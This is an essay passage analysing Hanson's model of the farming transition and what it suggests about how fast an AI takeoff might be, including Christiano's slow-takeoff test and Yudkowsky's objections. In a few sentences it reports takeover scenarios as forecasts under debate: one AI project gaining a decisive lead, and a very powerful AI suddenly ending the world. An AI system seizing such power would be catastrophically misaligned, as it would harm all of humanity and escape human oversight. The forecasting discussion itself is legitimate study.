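The solid part of Hanson's farming mode is that average growth was much faster after 10,000 BC than over the two million years before. This holds even if the population figures are badly wrong. If there were 12 million people in 10,000 BC, three times the usual estimate, and only 113 million in AD 1, two-thirds of the usual estimate, the population would still have doubled every 3,100 years between those dates. Before 10,000 BC, it would have doubled about every 195,000 years if it had started from 10,000 people in 2 million BC.

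However, an average over two million years is weak evidence of the growth rate in the last few thousand years before farming. Hanson has no figures between 750,000 and 10,000 BC. He assumes that the hunter population grew at one steady rate, so his curve can show a change in growth only after 10,000 BC. If growth had already risen when the ice age ended, or tens of thousands of years earlier, his method would still attribute most of the rise to farming.

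The model also assumes that growth was steady within the farming era. Doubling times in the atlas figures range from 500 to 2,100 years after 5000 BC, and the 909 years is an average across them. Garfinkel found that most of the regional radiocarbon studies he looked at show short bursts of population growth followed by stagnation or decline. If these bursts came at different times in different regions, world population could still have grown fairly steadily. Roodman thought this regional evidence was the best part of Garfinkel's review. He is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, though he knows of no simple theory that would produce them.

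Hanson's farming term also extends back long before farming began, because each mode grows at a constant rate forever and so must be present from the start in tiny amounts. Roodman objects that the seeds of every later revolution would then have existed two million years ago, too small to measure. With Hanson's values, the farming term could already support about 95,000 people in 10,000 BC, a date from which archaeologists have found no domesticated crops. Further back, it shrinks to the equivalent of one person in about 25,000 BC. It is a coincidence that this is close to when foragers at Ohalo II were cutting wild cereals, because the data don't constrain the term that early.

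Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This would explain why farming did not take over sooner, without assuming that it had long been growing unnoticed on a small scale. But the end of the ice age is a better-supported explanation for the timing, and the climate would have changed when it did regardless of how many foragers there were.

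## What the farming transition can tell us about AI takeoff

People who expect AI to transform the economy very quickly and people who expect it to take decades both cite the arrival of farming. Hanson counts farming as one of two known jumps in the world's growth rate and infers that the economy could one day double every week or two. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* (2024) argues that because farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, AI will probably take decades.

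Other recent writing cites farming mainly for its social harms. *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* lists hierarchy and disease among these harms, and the Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* stresses that inequality and landlords emerged over generations.

### A doubling time of weeks

In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson (2004) calculated that each growth mode had grown 150 to 300 times as fast as the one before it. His model gives fully developed industry a doubling time of about six years. Dividing that by 300 and by 150 gives the next mode a doubling time of roughly 7 to 15 days, close to his published forecast of 7 to 16.

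*Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, widened the range for the next doubling time to between a week and a month. But it quotes a current doubling time of 15 years and past jumps of 60-fold and 250-fold, which would give a range of three weeks to three months. The factor of 250 for farming is also uncertain because it depends on a guess about how many people were alive two million years ago.

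Hanson also calculated how fast the economy would grow each year if a new jump were as gradual as the rise of industry. Growth would rise from 6 per cent in 2040 to 8 per cent in 2042, 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044 and 500 per cent in 2046. He thinks the switch to farming was sharper, so a jump like that would give even less warning.

Hanson also had an economic argument. Land and energy are a small share of spending, so making them cheaper could not grow the whole economy much, but labour earns about 70 per cent of world income. Machines that could do almost everything people do would stop slow population growth from limiting economic growth. Hanson expected these machines to be software copies of scanned human brains, which now looks less likely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. His growth argument still applies to any machines that can do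 most mental work.

### One winner or many

Although Hanson expects extremely fast growth, he doubts that one machine or project would take over. He argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements, largely made by the people who build and use things. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says this makes AI unlikely to arrive without much warning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks one AI project could pull far ahead of the others. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that knowledge crosses borders, which keeps the most knowledgeable country from leaving the others behind. China could grow at 8 per cent a year while Australia grew at 3 per cent because China was importing what others had already learned. Early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, because their genetic improvements could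 not pass to another species. AI projects might resemble humans and chimpanzees if they kept their research secret or if improvements to one system did not work in another. He suggests that a lead of seven days could then become decisive.

The value of a lead depends on how fast the leader grows. If two projects grow at the same rate and one is *L* days ahead, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as large, where *D* is the doubling time in days. A seven-day lead makes the leader 1.4 times as large if the doubling time is two weeks, and 128 times as large if it is one day. So even growth as fast as Hanson predicts would not make a week's lead decisive. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a project that improves much faster than that.

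Crops were easy to share, as the spread of wheat to Gansu shows, and no single village kept them to itself. But in Denmark, farmers almost entirely replaced the foragers within a few centuries. Farming gave an advantage to farmers in general, and people who had not taken it up could still lose badly.

### Yudkowsky's objections to the comparison

Yudkowsky thinks farming is the wrong precedent for AI. Forecasting from similar past cases works well for predicting when someone will finish their Christmas shopping, because this year is much like last year. It works less well when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. Farming and industry both depended on ordinary human brains, and he sees no reason why their growth patterns should continue once AI does the thinking.

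He also points out that forecasters choose different past cases and get different answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from steady improvements in computer chips, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone in an online discussion chose failed prophecies of a new world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this "reference class tennis" and notes that Yudkowsky has his own favourites, including nuclear weapons and the evolution of humans from apes.

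His complaint about precision is the hardest to answer. He thinks nobody can know enough to say that the next doubling time will be between a month and a year, and Hanson's range is even narrower. Two jumps, one of them reconstructed from guesses about ancient populations, cannot support a range that narrow. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel likewise concludes that the long-run record gives less reason to expect a growth explosion than people might suppose.

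Farming may still be useful as evidence. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* suggests the reasonable rule of trusting a historical trend only if reasoning about causes leads to roughly the same answer. Nobody would use economic trends to predict the effect of a 100-megaton bomb, for example. By this rule, farming could be informative about the parts of an AI transition that work in a similar way, such as how long people take to reorganise their lives around a new technology.

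### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano proposed making the dispute about speed precise by calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The order matters because an economy that doubled in four years would be an unmistakable warning, and people would have some time to test AI systems and prepare. He expects a slow takeoff but puts the chance of a fast one at about a third.

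Applying the test to farming requires a substitute for the one-year doubling. Farming's own doubling time, 909 years in Hanson's model, is a natural choice, and four times that is about 3,600 years. Suppose foraging produces a constant 1 unit, farming produces *y*, and world output is simply their sum. Output has doubled when farming has grown from *y* to 1 + 2*y*, which takes

909 × log₂(2 + 1/*y*) years.

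If farming starts at one-fourteenth the size of foraging, it has to double exactly four times, at 909 years each, before the combined total doubles once. That first doubling of the total takes 3,636 years and leaves farming slightly larger than foraging. The next takes about 1,400 years, and only later ones come close to 909. Farming counts as a slow takeoff because the long doubling is complete before any of the short ones begin.

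It passes more narrowly in Hanson's preferred version, where the switch is sharper and the doubling after the 3,636-year one takes only about 1,000 years.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* applies the same addition to AI and finds a threshold between slow and fast takeoffs. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the whole economy begins when AI produces as much as people do. Over the previous four years, AI output would have grown from almost nothing, which is enough to double the total once ordinary growth is included. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. The economy would have grown only modestly before then, so the takeoff would count as fast.

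The same threshold applies to farming, which triples in about 1,440 years if it doubles every 909 years. Farming therefore passes the test for doublings shorter than roughly 1,400 years but fails it for longer ones. In this model, for example, no 8,000-year doubling was complete before the first 2,000-year doubling began.

The result therefore depends on the period chosen. One year is a fifteenth of the present economy's doubling time of about 15 years. The foraging economy's doubling time was 224,000 years in Hanson's model, and a fifteenth of that is about 15,000 years. No 60,000-year doubling came before the first 15,000-year one, so farming was a fast takeoff on that scale.

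AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched historical estimates of world output for fast takeoffs, in which output doubles in n years before it has ever doubled in 4n years. It found only two apparent cases, both in the farming transition. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years before 4000 BC, most likely without an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000 years.

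The first result conflicts with the simple addition model, but only by a small margin. The population figures behind such estimates put the world at 7 million people in 4000 BC and, assuming steady growth between the listed dates, about 4.4 million in 8000 BC. If the earlier number was really 3.5 million, the population doubled in those 4,000 years and farming would pass the test. An error of 20 per cent would reverse the result, and the figures are much less accurate than that. The second result is more secure, because AI Impacts calculates that the population would have taken about 45,000 years to double at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC.

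Yudkowsky expects AI to fail the test in a way that farming cannot help to predict. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed a future in which regulation and slow adoption keep useful AI out of the economic statistics. Yudkowsky expects output to follow its usual trend until a very powerful AI suddenly ends the world. This scenario does not require anyone to adopt AI, whereas farming raised output because more households took it up.

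### Two months or several years

In Hanson's fitted model, the switch to farming took about 2,400 years, which is 1.1 per cent of the foraging economy's doubling time, or 2.6 doublings of the farming economy. The table shows different ways of converting that duration to an AI transition. It does the same for the switch to industry and for the version of the model in which the foraging and farming economies are simply added together.

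| Measure carried over to AI | Farming, as fitted | Farming, simple addition | Industry, as fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 2,400 years | 5,800 years | 430 years |
| Same share of a 15-year doubling time | 2 months | 5 months | 7 years |
| Same number of new doublings, one a year | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 67 years |
| Same number of new doublings, one every two weeks | 5 weeks | 3 months | 2.6 years |

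The figures in the rows for yearly doubling are slightly too low because today's economy would keep growing during the switch, whereas the foraging economy hardly grew.

The estimates of two months and 2.6 years both come from the farming transition, but they assume different jumps in growth. If a transition lasts 2.6 doublings at the new growth rate, one that takes two months implies a new doubling time of about three weeks, some 250 times as fast as today. The 2.6-year estimate assumes an economy that doubles every year, which is only 15 times as fast as today. So anyone who cites farming as evidence for a transition of a few months is already assuming a jump in growth as large as farming's.

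The choice of measure should depend on what determines the speed of the transition. The old economy's doubling time is the weakest choice, since slow population growth 100,000 years ago had no obvious effect on how long farmers took to spread from Greece to Britain. Counting the new economy's doublings makes more sense if the new sector has to outgrow the old one. Calendar time is better for delays caused by people learning, building or negotiating, because these don't automatically speed up when software does.

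### Delays that AI does not share

Much of farming's slowness came from plant biology. Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, which is 768 years in an annual cereal. With an advantage of 0.4 per cent, roughly the average implied by the barley record, the same formula gives about 5,800 years. By contrast, a programmer can design a new mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day or less.

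Farming also spread only as fast as people could clear land and bring in harvests in each new place. A company can copy a finished program to another continent on the day it is released. But the copies still need chips and electricity, so the supply of data centres could limit how many can run.

Nobody in the Neolithic was trying to raise the world's growth rate. Even if farmers deliberately chose cereals that held their grain, as Gopher and colleagues think, they wanted an easier harvest. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most kinds of work. That aim should make the AI transition shorter, but Christiano argues that it should also make the transition smoother. People who want a technology to be useful look for every improvement, so they are less likely to leave a large gain undiscovered until the end.

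These differences are large enough that AI forecasts should use neither the thousands of years barley took to change nor the kilometre a year at which farming spread.

### Delays that could return

Farming became much more productive when people added storage, irrigation and ploughs, which took longer to develop than the first crops. Later technologies also needed accompanying changes. The IMF (2025) points out that steam power required moving workers into factories and electricity required redesigning production lines. According to *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories. Owners got the full benefit only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

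Some parts of the economy also adopt new methods slowly. Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that inefficient sectors, many of them run or subsidised by governments, tend to become a larger share of the economy and will not use AI well for some time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* that computers took 15 years to show up clearly in the economic data.

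Hanson once wrote that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. Hal Finney, who circulated the 2004 essay, wondered how that fitted with a forecast of the economy doubling every week or two. The essay argues that people remained the limit on growth because past machines mostly helped them work, and that machines that replaced human workers altogether would remove that limit.

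Commenters on *Big tech transitions are slow* make the same distinction. One compares adopting a tool, which can take an organisation decades, with hiring a capable immigrant, who can start work within weeks and look for opportunities without help. Another argues that AI could do the engineering needed to integrate it into a business, which would shorten the delay further.

Foragers in the Rhine and Meuse wetlands added crops to their existing way of life over some 2,500 years, whereas in Denmark newcomers who already knew how to farm took over quickly. The wetlands are the closer comparison if AI remains something people have to learn to use, and Denmark is closer if AI systems can run a whole business. Unlike the farming population in Denmark, however, a new AI-run firm could grow without its workers having children.

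The history of maize suggests that a slow transition could turn into a fast one. People grew maize as a minor food for thousands of years while its cobs slowly improved, and then people in Belize came to depend on it within about 700 years. An AI system that does most of a job but needs constant checking may likewise change little about how people work. Once it no longer needs checking, employers could reorganise quickly, even if its abilities had improved steadily.

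*Explosive growth from substitution* contrasts farming, which left people as dependent on land as before, with the Industrial Revolution, when coal and steam power made the economy less dependent on land. British land rents stayed almost flat after 1750 even though the population, wages and the stock of capital all grew quickly.

The post calls the Neolithic gain in productivity equally large, but that can be true only of food per hectare, since Bowles found that early cereal farmers probably got less food per hour than foragers. Still, the contrast helps explain why population booms among early farmers ended. For AI, the equivalent question is whether its supply chain, from chip factories to power stations, will keep needing human labour. The post proposes tracking labour's share of that supply chain over time. If the share stayed high, AI could raise output a great deal and still leave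 growth limited by the number of workers.

### A fast-growing sector in an ordinary economy

So far, rapid growth in AI has not produced unusual growth in the wider economy. The revenue of Anthropic, a leading AI company, has multiplied from year to year. But Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, points out that GDP growth is still lower than in the 1960s, even though computing productivity keeps doubling.

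A small sector can grow that quickly and barely affect total output. If it makes up 0.1 per cent of an economy and grows twelvefold in a year, it adds only about 1 per cent to output. Farming would have been just as hard to see in world output when a few villages in Southwest Asia were planting cereals. Harford remarks that another doubling of agricultural productivity would now barely register in GDP, because farming has become such a small part of modern economies.

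Twelvefold growth would be far above the threefold threshold that separates slow from fast takeoffs in Christiano's test. Even 50 per cent growth a quarter would be about fivefold a year. If total AI output grew at such a rate until it rivalled everything else people produce, the takeoff would count as fast.

But one company's revenue is a poor measure of AI's total output, and Hanson cautions that most fast-growing sectors slow down because innovators use up the easy ideas first. He found no technology between 1950 and 2003 that visibly changed the growth of the world economy. The takeoff would count as slow only if AI output were growing no more than about threefold a year by the time it made up a large share of world output.
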